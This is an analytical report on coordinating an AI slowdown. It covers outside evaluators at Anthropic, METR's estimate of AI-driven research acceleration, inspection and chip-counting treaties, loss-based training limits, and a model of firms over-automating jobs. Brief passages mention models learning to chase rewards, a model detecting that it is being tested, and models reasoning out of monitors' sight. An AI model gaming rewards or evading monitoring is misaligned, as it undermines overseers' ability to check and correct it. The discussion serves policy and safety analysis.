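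Before the present calls to slow down, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the other developers should pause related work too. The paper singled out antitrust law as an obstacle. One version of the scheme avoids this problem by making the pause a legal requirement.

Congress can also grant an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic so that rival suppliers could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Amodei's appeal for government support implies that the labs had no such protection in September, and the accord's four layers don't provide it. Antitrust law is a real obstacle, but one that Washington could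 remove if it wanted the companies to slow down together.

### Six guests with laptops

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still make them remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish.

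*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the evaluators' access as permanent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes, and argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it checks. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff and that it works from a research centre that some lab employees share, and an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

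Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Gyges is more convincing on this point. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change, and the bank can't send them away. METR can only observe and publish, though publication still has some effect, as Anthropic found in November.

AI companies kept releasing new models. About two weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic published the system card (the safety report that comes with a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5. By mid-November, the research group Epoch AI was comparing still newer releases in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The September calls had not produced a visible gap in either lab's release schedule, though nobody had promised to stop releasing models.

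### Twice as fast

On 5 November METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation begun in August, before the embedded team arrived. Its researchers studied data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

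The estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so what used to be a year's progress now takes between four and nine months. Lorica reports that the figure falls to 1.4 times if METR includes models from other labs. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but METR's claim is narrower. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, and messier work may be improving more slowly.

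Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". As Mowshowitz notes, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. The acceleration shows clearly only when the unreleased models are included, so anyone relying on public releases to monitor a slowdown would have missed much of it.

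METR also criticized Anthropic's earlier public statements. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in an unpublished version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

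The number matters because of the threshold in Anthropic's July policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended share-offering document, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed.

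METR compared the period since October 2025 with the 19 months before it, so most of the faster progress came before Amodei's essay. The findings therefore don't show that Anthropic sped up after calling for a slowdown. The acceleration was his main reason for writing. If AI has doubled the pace, a lab that promised to slow down would have to halve its pace just to return to the speed of 2025.

### Were they trapped, or acting in their own interest?

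Much of this conduct fits people who fear the technology but can't realistically slow down alone. They made their behaviour easier to inspect, asked for tools to help them coordinate, and proposed laws that would bind them. Anthropic let in investigators who then contradicted its public report. The hundreds of employees who signed the July letter had little to gain personally, and many hold shares that might lose value in a slowdown.

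People who wanted a reputation for caution without sacrificing anything might have done most of what the companies did. By the time Amodei proposed speed limits in November, Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown, so the proposal was unlikely to require any sacrifice from Anthropic soon. Critics had already accused the companies of seeking rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Anthropic also had two defensible descriptions to choose from, and it gave the public the more comfortable one, "not yet by a factor of 2".

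The redactions fit either interpretation, because a company would hide methods that could help its rivals go faster whether it sincerely feared a race or wanted to protect its trade secrets.

In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. An agreement that bound every rival would address only the first reason. Rivalry can explain why Anthropic won't slow down alone, but Amodei would have reasons to keep building even without a rival. He does say he wants a slower pace. Congress could test how much he and the other chief executives mean it by offering their companies a speed limit or an antitrust exemption, which a company that kept up its pace only because of rivals would accept.

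## Could each side check that the other had slowed down?

A country or a lab that agrees to slow down risks being overtaken by a rival that secretly carries on. Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping the agreement, can make that risk small enough to accept. The Trump–Xi summits produced no inspections, so each government still has no agreed way to check whether the other is keeping its promises about AI.

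In the RAND example where a race does each country 30 units of harm, a country should hold back only if it is more than 53% sure that its rival will do the same. If inspectors have a 90% chance of spotting a cheat early enough for the other country to speed up too and cancel the head start, the average gain from cheating and the average loss from being cheated both fall to a tenth. The country then needs to be only about 5% sure. If a race does just 10 units of harm, both countries race when there are no checks, but restraint becomes stable once the chance of timely detection passes 37.5%.

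Inspectors therefore need to catch cheating quickly, though they don't need to catch every case. In late 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A side that cheated undetected for a year could gain more than that lead.

### Counting the chips

The institute made this estimate in a draft treaty it published that November. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could go on using the AI they already have. The treaty would work like this:

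1. **Limit training.** The treaty measures a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic sums that a chip performs. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller ones alone.
2. **Find the chips.** Governments trace existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and they track new chips from the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
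3. **Watch what the chips do.** Inspectors get continuous physical access so that they can tell whether chips are training a new model or running an old one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of the visits.
4. **Restrict research.** The treaty forbids research that would make frontier AI more capable or the checks less reliable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors interview researchers and confirm that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods.
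5. **Enforce the rules.** Members deny AI chips to countries that stay out. They answer violations with sanctions and visa bans, and if those fail they may act to disrupt the offender's project.

The limits on chips and on training support each other. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a project small enough to escape monitoring would be very slow.

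Scher and colleagues are frank about the drawbacks of their proposal. They don't like restricting research and admit that the ban might have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Their numbers are best guesses. Because the treaty leaves the chips intact, a country that broke it openly might build a dangerous system quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories could add a decade or more to the time needed. There was also no political will for any of this when they wrote.

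They thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that it wouldn't stay sufficient indefinitely. It mostly controls training. Once existing models can do much of the work of inventing better ones, inspectors would also have to control how people run those models, which is far more intrusive. METR's estimate that AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests this point is close, if it hasn't already passed.

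### Reading the logs

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, argue that people can verify a slowdown. Their plan, which they call *whole-lab inspection*, starts with the labs rather than the chips. They are answering sceptics who often say that a slowdown must wait for devices that can monitor chips without revealing secrets, and that a determined government could fool today's versions.

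After a political shock, the United States could put inspectors into its own labs and offer China a reciprocal arrangement, in which each country's inspectors would work inside the other's labs and data centres. They could question staff, examine equipment, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but not change anything. Labs already keep most of these records. There would be far too many for a person to read, so inspectors could use AI to pick out suspicious items.

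Inspectors who can see all this can enforce much more detailed rules than a limit on the size of training runs. They could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and ask whether each one is meant to make AI more capable. They could limit how long AI agents work without a human, and stop agents from launching training runs themselves. They could also measure how much a model improves during its later training, allow work on safety or medicine, and refuse other kinds of work.

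A serious agreement would probably need both plans, because each gives inspectors information that the other misses. Inspectors who count chips can tell that a data centre is training a model, but not whether the model is meant to design weapons or predict how proteins fold. They could learn that from a lab's logs, but only if they know the lab exists.

### Hidden projects, stolen secrets and closed doors

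The most obvious way to cheat is to hide a lab from inspectors. Choussat and Khoja would compare the computing power each country declares with the production and sales records of the few companies that make advanced chips, and use satellite pictures and electricity data to look for gaps. This should work well for new chips. Scher and colleagues worry more about existing ones, because even a small share of them could be enough to train a dangerous system. They don't think voluntary declarations would reassure anybody, since each government would assume the other was holding some chips back. A hidden project also needs skilled people, and the treaty proposal estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could do this research. That makes interviews and rewards for whistleblowers more useful than they would be against a drug laboratory.

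Trade secrets are a harder problem. Choussat and Khoja argue that states can already steal them by hacking labs or by bribing or threatening employees, so inspections would not change much. They are right that theft is possible, but an inspector with access to the code could take nearly everything, while a thief usually gets fragments. Anthropic was unwilling to publish most of the evidence that METR, a friendly visitor, found most informative. Shared methods would make coming second less damaging, which favours restraint, but the United States has the lead and its government is unlikely to want to lose it.

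Military work makes inspection harder, because American labs sell models to the Pentagon and neither government wants the other's inspectors reading its war plans. The institute's treaty would partly solve this by letting countries keep running existing models. An inspector at a military data centre would only need to know that the chips were not training a forbidden model, and armed forces could still adapt a model to their own data if the run stayed below 10²² FLOP. Inspecting whole labs would require separating a lab's military projects from everything else, and the lab could hide a training run among the projects inspectors weren't allowed to see.

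A government might also refuse to let inspectors in, or throw them out later. Choussat and Khoja think the other side could still slow it down by cutting off chip supplies, sabotaging suppliers or attacking training runs with malicious software. Some of that might work, but they themselves warn that in an all-out race, retaliatory sabotage could spiral into a wider conflict. A threat to speed up again in response is more believable and less likely to start a fight.

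### Why computing power is a leaky measure

Computing power is the easiest thing for inspectors to check from outside, because large training runs need thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing power.

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take one twenty-seventh as much after three years. The 16 unmonitored H100s that once needed two years to train it could then do so in under a month. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. The institute therefore wants to restrict research as well as training. Otherwise, inspectors would have to monitor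 smaller and smaller clusters until they reached home computers.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, describes a model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open model, with about one fiftieth of the computing. The run cost around $500,000 and took roughly half the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, well below the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would still have required inspectors to approve and monitor the run, but a rule based only on that limit would have allowed it.

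Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable yet, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far fewer. California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold in their frontier AI laws, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. That would help for a while, but as algorithms improve, highly capable models would fall below that threshold too.

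A limit on a lab's total computing power would hold up better than a limit on any single run, because labs need many chips for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, even when the final run is fairly small. It would also slow, but not stop, the search for better algorithms.

### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested on 22 November 2026 that labs measure what training achieves instead of what goes into it. The two main stages of training are pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of examples, and then reinforcement learning. *Pretraining loss*, often expressed as *perplexity*, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, so lower is better.

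*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that the other methods mainly harness it. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as a first step, although they show competitors where the company stands. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Labs would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet some concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the programs that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

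Loss has advantages over computing power as the basis for a limit. It falls when algorithms improve, so a lab can't get around the limit by becoming more efficient. It has kept falling steadily after models reached the top score on many ordinary tests. A lab can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it may give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for.

The limit might soon start to bind. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when OpenAI's measure falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the recent pace, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

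Labs can't yet compare their prediction scores directly, because they test on different collections of text and cut text into pieces of different sizes. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic uses more pieces per word, which makes each piece easier to predict, so its models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. A shared test run by somebody independent would solve most of the problem.

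### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own figures in return, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The most serious is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Kaplan compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an Anthropic index that combines many tests of ability:

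| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. 机器之心 reports the same pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Before Kaplan wrote, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have let through nearly everything OpenAI released in those years.

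Kaplan also thinks labs could easily cheat. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a lab could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse although the finished model was just as good. This would barely hurt the lab, because customers never see the loss. To get a low score on tests of the finished model, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could still be extremely capable even though its measured perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that at once but might miss a subtler trick, and some honest changes in training method would be hard to tell from tricks.

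Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and a mistake in the rewards of one can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. The company says faulty environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. Kaplan also compares four models that went through later training at the same time. In automated audits for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19. The score fell with each larger model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

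Those four scores are weak evidence, as Kaplan accepts, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. OpenAI has also found that models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve at the same time, but nobody has shown that they will improve fast enough, so his third drawback is the weakest of the three.

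Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, but would also measure the finished model's ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise thinks that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as models' performance. Kaplan also supports Amodei's suggestion that a lab wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research.

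Kaplan's objections are hard to dismiss as self-serving, because a limit on ability might well restrict Anthropic first. Its best unreleased model scored 186.3 in November, against 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, since the company tested its own models in their best internal set-up and had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model.

Larsen and colleagues, whose AI Futures Project wants a long delay, accept most of the criticisms of Pachocki's idea but support it anyway. They think labs could amend a flawed standard later and that having one at all would be the main achievement. Their biggest worry is that labs would keep discovering better algorithms during the slowdown without using them. If the agreement broke down, or somebody stole the discoveries, AI could quickly advance almost to where it would have been without the slowdown. The reward for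 cheating would therefore grow each month that the agreement lasted. They would also limit research into pretraining algorithms, which is the most unpopular part of the institute's treaty.

A limit on a model's loss or ability also needs inspectors inside the lab. They would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to see whether the lab had hidden any of its abilities. Outsiders can't confirm even a simple delay. On 30 November, according to 机器之心, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, a modest exception to the rule that labs won't slow down alone. Rivals can't tell from Anthropic's releases whether it is keeping this promise, but the evaluators it has already let in might be able to.

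### Missiles, germs and refrigerators

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other while they had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required them to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the destruction, and for 13 years each country kept a team outside one of the other's missile factories. A later treaty, START, let inspectors count the warheads on a missile under covers that concealed the warheads' design. Choussat and Khoja take this as proof that rivals can accept inspectors in very sensitive places if they are frightened enough.

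The 1987 missile treaty is good evidence that rivals can agree to inspections, but weaker evidence that inspections would work for AI. Inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build better ones, whereas an inspector who reads a lab's code learns how to build better AI. The comparison suits chip inspections better. The treaty's later history also shows that inspections need to last. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

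The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a treaty has no inspections. It opened for signature in 1972 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that the checks would not catch cheats and would expose defence work and trade secrets. People now raise the same objections to inspecting AI labs. AI is easier to check in one respect, because a frontier model still needs far more special equipment than a biological weapon does.

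The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, relied more on money than on inspectors. Its members stopped trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as others joined. Richer members also paid poorer ones to switch. Some cheating occurred, but atmospheric measurements revealed it. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas, which they later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

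Access to advanced chips could serve as a similar reward for joining an AI agreement, since only a few companies can make them. But the chemical industry had another reason to cooperate, because DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes and could profit from a ban on the old product. An AI lab under a speed limit would have its existing models to sell, and it would keep earning well from them only while every serious rival was under the same limit.

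## Can companies together cut more jobs than is good for them?

The companies that buy AI far outnumber the frontier labs that sell it, and they could fall into a trap of their own. People who lose their jobs to AI have less to spend, and some of the money they stop spending would have gone to their old employer's competitors. An employer that ignores its competitors' lost sales will automate more than is good for the industry as a whole. If every employer does this, they may all earn less than they could have.

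*The AI Layoff Trap*, a March 2026 paper by Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University, models this idea mathematically. In Boston University's summary, published on Business Wire as *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”*, Tsoukalas says each layoff gives every company "a tiny pinch" but no company feels the full effect of its own layoffs.

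### Five companies with the same customers

In the model, *N* identical companies sell to the same customers. Each has the same number of positions and decides what share of them to hand over to AI. The decision depends on three quantities:

- *s* is the saving on each automated position, which is the wage *w* minus the cost of the AI.
- *ℓ* is the spending that the industry loses when AI displaces one worker. It equals λ(1 − η)*w*, where η is the share of the old wage that the worker gets back from a new job or from benefits, and λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products.
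- *k* is the integration cost, which measures how quickly automation gets harder. Companies start with the easy work. Once a company has automated a share α of its positions, fitting AI into the next one costs *k*α.

A company keeps the whole of *s*. The lost spending hits all *N* companies equally, so the company that caused it bears only *ℓ*/*N*. It goes on automating until the cost of integrating the next position equals what remains of the saving, which happens at

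chosen rate = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

A single owner of all the companies would count the whole of *ℓ* and stop earlier, at

jointly best rate = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

The difference between them is the over-automation gap, the extra work that competing companies automate beyond the level that would maximise their joint profit:

gap = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

With a wage of 1 and an AI cost of 0.3, *s* = 0.7. If displaced workers recover 30% of their wages and all workers spend half their income in the industry, then *ℓ* = 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. With *k* = 1 and five companies, each company bears only 0.07 of the 0.35 in lost spending and automates 63% of its positions. The five together would do best if each automated 35%.

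If they all stopped at 35%, each would gain about 0.061 per position compared with no automation, or 6% of a wage. At 63% each gains only about 0.022. The next table shows one company's gain per position when it and its four competitors make different choices:

| | Competitors automate 35% | Competitors automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| **Company automates 35%** | 0.061 | −0.017 |
| **Company automates 63%** | 0.100 | 0.022 |

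Whatever its competitors do, the company earns 0.039 more by automating 63%. The five are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma.

The jointly best automation rate is best only for the companies' owners. Workers' income falls by about 25% when companies automate 35% of positions and by 44% when they automate 63%. Under the same formulas, a government that valued a euro of wages only half as much as a euro of profit would allow no automation in this example.

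When AI is expensive, companies can end up worse off than before they had it. At an AI cost of 0.8, the saving of 0.2 is smaller than the lost spending of 0.35, so the companies would together do best by automating nothing. Five competing companies would still automate 13% of positions, and each would lose about 0.028 per position as a result.

### Do rivals force a company's hand?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this an arms race, although a company in their basic model does not react to its rivals. Its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales, and it can't win those sales back by laying off its own staff. It automates 63% of its positions because AI is cheaper than people, and it would automate the same share even if its rivals automated nothing.

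In the basic model, holding back on automation always lowers a company's profit, but holding back a little costs it very little. A company that automated 58% of positions instead of 63% would give up 0.00125 per position, about an eighth of one per cent of a wage, because automating the last few positions saves barely more than it costs to integrate AI. Its four rivals would together gain 0.014, about eleven times as much, and its own workers would gain 0.035. Cutting back to 35% would cost the company about thirty times as much as cutting back to 58%. The paper's claim that no company can afford to hold back is therefore too strong.

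The gap widens with more competitors, because each company bears a smaller share of the spending it destroys. On the same figures, a monopolist would automate 35% of positions, two companies 52.5% each, and a very large number of companies almost 70%, the level at which the gain in profit disappears.

Cheaper AI leads to more automation but doesn't change the gap between the rate companies choose and the rate that would be best for them jointly. If the cost of AI fell from 0.3 to 0.2, both rates would rise by ten percentage points. More productive AI widens the gap. If AI gets more done in each position than a person did, a company that automates can produce more and take sales from its rivals. This gives every company an extra reason to automate, though none gains market share when they all do it. In this version, rivals do put pressure on a company, because it loses customers to them if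 it holds back. If AI gets 10% more done and each position brings in sales roughly equal to a wage, the chosen rate rises from 63% to about 70%, while the jointly best rate stays at 35%.

Unpopular Front, a left-wing newsletter, sees the paper as restating Karl Marx's idea that competition forces companies into acts that harm them all. The newsletter also cites the economist James Crotty, who argued that companies often make huge investments because they fear a rival will do so first. Crotty's argument fits the version of the model with more productive AI well, but not the basic version, in which companies invest to cut their own costs and copying a rival's investment would not protect them from any harm it does.

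### Why a pact would not hold

Suppose the five companies agreed to automate no more than 35% of positions. Each could then gain 0.039 per position by quietly going back to 63%, and its partners would find it hard to see how much of its work AI was doing. A company could also gain by staying out of the pact. If the other four signed and chose the rate that was best for the four of them, they would automate 42% of positions and gain 0.044 each, twice what they earn without a pact. The fifth company would gain 0.081, more than the 0.061 it would get by joining.

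Companies compete with each other year after year, so they could try to limit automation by threatening to automate more if any of them exceeds the limit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this would work, because companies can't easily undo automation and because it is hard to spot one cheat among many companies. An agreement between competitors to limit automation could also run into the same competition law that worries the labs.

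*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of what companies could achieve by agreement. It describes service firms that replace part of their teams with AI and pay an outside supplier for it according to use. Money that used to pay local wages then leaves the area, and so do the extra dividends if the owners live elsewhere. As other firms lay people off, the local market shrinks until a firm can no longer sell enough to support a full team. It then automates to cut its overheads and survive on fewer customers, even if AI does the work no better than the old team. Lower wages do not reliably stop this, because they make a team cheaper to keep but also leave workers with less to spend.

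If the other firms keep their people, however, sales stay high enough for each firm to keep its own. The firms are therefore in a coordination game. If they all use AI to help their staff, they earn higher profits than if they all automate, and none has a reason to change course. A credible promise could be enough to keep them there. But firms may lose confidence in one another, and *The Reverse Big Push* finds that better unattended AI can lead them to automate while the more profitable outcome is still available.

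This model might fit a town where restaurants, accountants and shops rely on one another's staff as customers. It does not fit a software company that sells all over the world, because no promise among local employers would protect its sales.

### Which policies would close the gap?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies and conclude that only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. A policy changes how much a company automates only if it changes what the company gains or loses by automating the next position, and several popular ideas don't do that.

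A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount whether or not they have lost a job. Companies sell more, but automating a position still saves 0.7 and costs the company 0.07 in sales, so the company still automates 63%. The higher profits may attract new competitors and widen the gap. A payment only to displaced workers is different because it replaces some of the spending that would otherwise disappear.

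A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. If the government takes a quarter of all profit, the most profitable rate of automation stays the same.

Worker shareholding helps a little, because workers who receive profits spend some of them in the industry. But even if workers received all the profit, they would spend only half of it there, and the gap would shrink from 28 to 23 percentage points. Companies would not hand out shares for this purpose, because each would get back only ten cents in sales for every euro it gave away. Bargaining between a company and its workers can't close the gap either, because much of the damage falls on the owners of other companies, who take no part in the talks.

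Retraining works better. If displaced workers recovered 60% of their old wages instead of 30%, the gap would fall to 16 points. At 100% it would disappear. If they went on to earn more than before, companies would automate too little, because each would ignore the richer customers it was creating for its rivals. It is uncertain whether retraining can succeed this well in practice. One version of the paper's abstract says that "only" an automation tax can correct the problem. The version that Unpopular Front quotes omits "only" and fits the formulas better.

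The automation tax charges a company for the sales that its rivals lose, which is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.28 per automated position in the example. This reduces the company's saving per position from 0.7 to 0.42. The company also loses 0.07 in sales of its own, which leaves 0.35, so it automates 35% of positions, the rate that is best for the companies as a group.

Whether companies would welcome the tax depends on how the government uses the revenue. At 35% automation, they would pay 0.098 for every position they have, automated or not, which is more than the 0.061 they gain from automating. They would be better off than in the untaxed race only if they got back at least 60% of the revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the revenue on income support and retraining for displaced workers. Some of that money would return to companies as sales, and successful retraining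 would allow a lower tax later. But companies would have good reason to oppose a tax whose revenue mostly went elsewhere, even if it solved the problem they had created for each other.

The tax would also be awkward to collect. If a bank doubled its business without hiring anyone, officials would have to decide how many positions it had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll and purchasing records would give a usable estimate, and a rough tax would still recover much of the lost profit. Business Wire notes that a country that imposed the tax alone might drive the work abroad. Unpopular Front argues that a tax is too modest for so deep a problem and calls for society to coordinate investment directly. Somebody would then have to decide which work to automate, a choice the tax leaves to people who know the work.

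### How much spending really disappears?

The size of the gap depends heavily on *ℓ*, and the example uses a high value, since hardly anyone spends half of their income on their own industry's products. A call-centre worker, for example, buys few call-centre services. If workers spent 5% of their income in their own industry, five companies would automate 69.3% of positions, compared with the 66.5% that would be best for them jointly, and the trap would barely matter. An exporter's own layoffs threaten its sales even less, because most of its customers live abroad and work for other employers.

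Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model of one industry understates the danger, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. They have a point if AI displaces people across the whole economy at once. But millions of companies would then share the damage, and an agreement within one industry could do little about it.

The example also makes a pessimistic assumption about new jobs. A 1993 study of Pennsylvania by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms suffered lasting losses of about 25% of their earnings. Losses of that size would put η at about 0.75 and cut the gap from 28 points to 10. AI could be worse than past shocks, because it may learn newly created jobs faster than displaced people can move into them. The paper relies on that possibility, but there is little evidence yet for or against it.

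Some economists think people will find new work even if AI outperforms them at everything. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, supposes that AI is 100 times as good as people at coding and ten times as good at caring for patients in person. To provide what a person could in an hour of care, AI gives up ten hours' worth of human coding, whereas the person gives up only one, so it makes sense to leave care to people. Albrecht accepts that pay may still fall, so the argument is a reason to expect η to be above zero but doesn't show that it will reach one.

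In February 2026, before the paper came out, Albrecht criticized an essay by Citrini Research, which the paper also cites, about an imagined crisis in 2028. In the essay, layoffs cut spending, which leads to more automation and more layoffs, with nothing to stop the spiral. Albrecht argues that falling prices would stop it, since AI makes services cheaper and people then buy more of them. He points out that banks employed more tellers after cash machines arrived, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. (Teller numbers later fell as customers moved to online banking.) According to Fortune (2026), the investment firm Citadel gave a similar reply, arguing that higher productivity lowers prices and so lets people buy more with their incomes.

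When prices fall, companies can still automate too much for their own good, but society as a whole may lose less than the paper suggests. In the basic model, companies produce the same amount whether people or AI do the work, and when customers have less to spend, prices fall until everything sells. Customers who kept their incomes get the same goods for less, so part of what the owners lose is a gain for these customers. The paper leaves out this gain because it adds up only wages and profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede something close to this when they say that their money figures understate the benefits if AI raises output.

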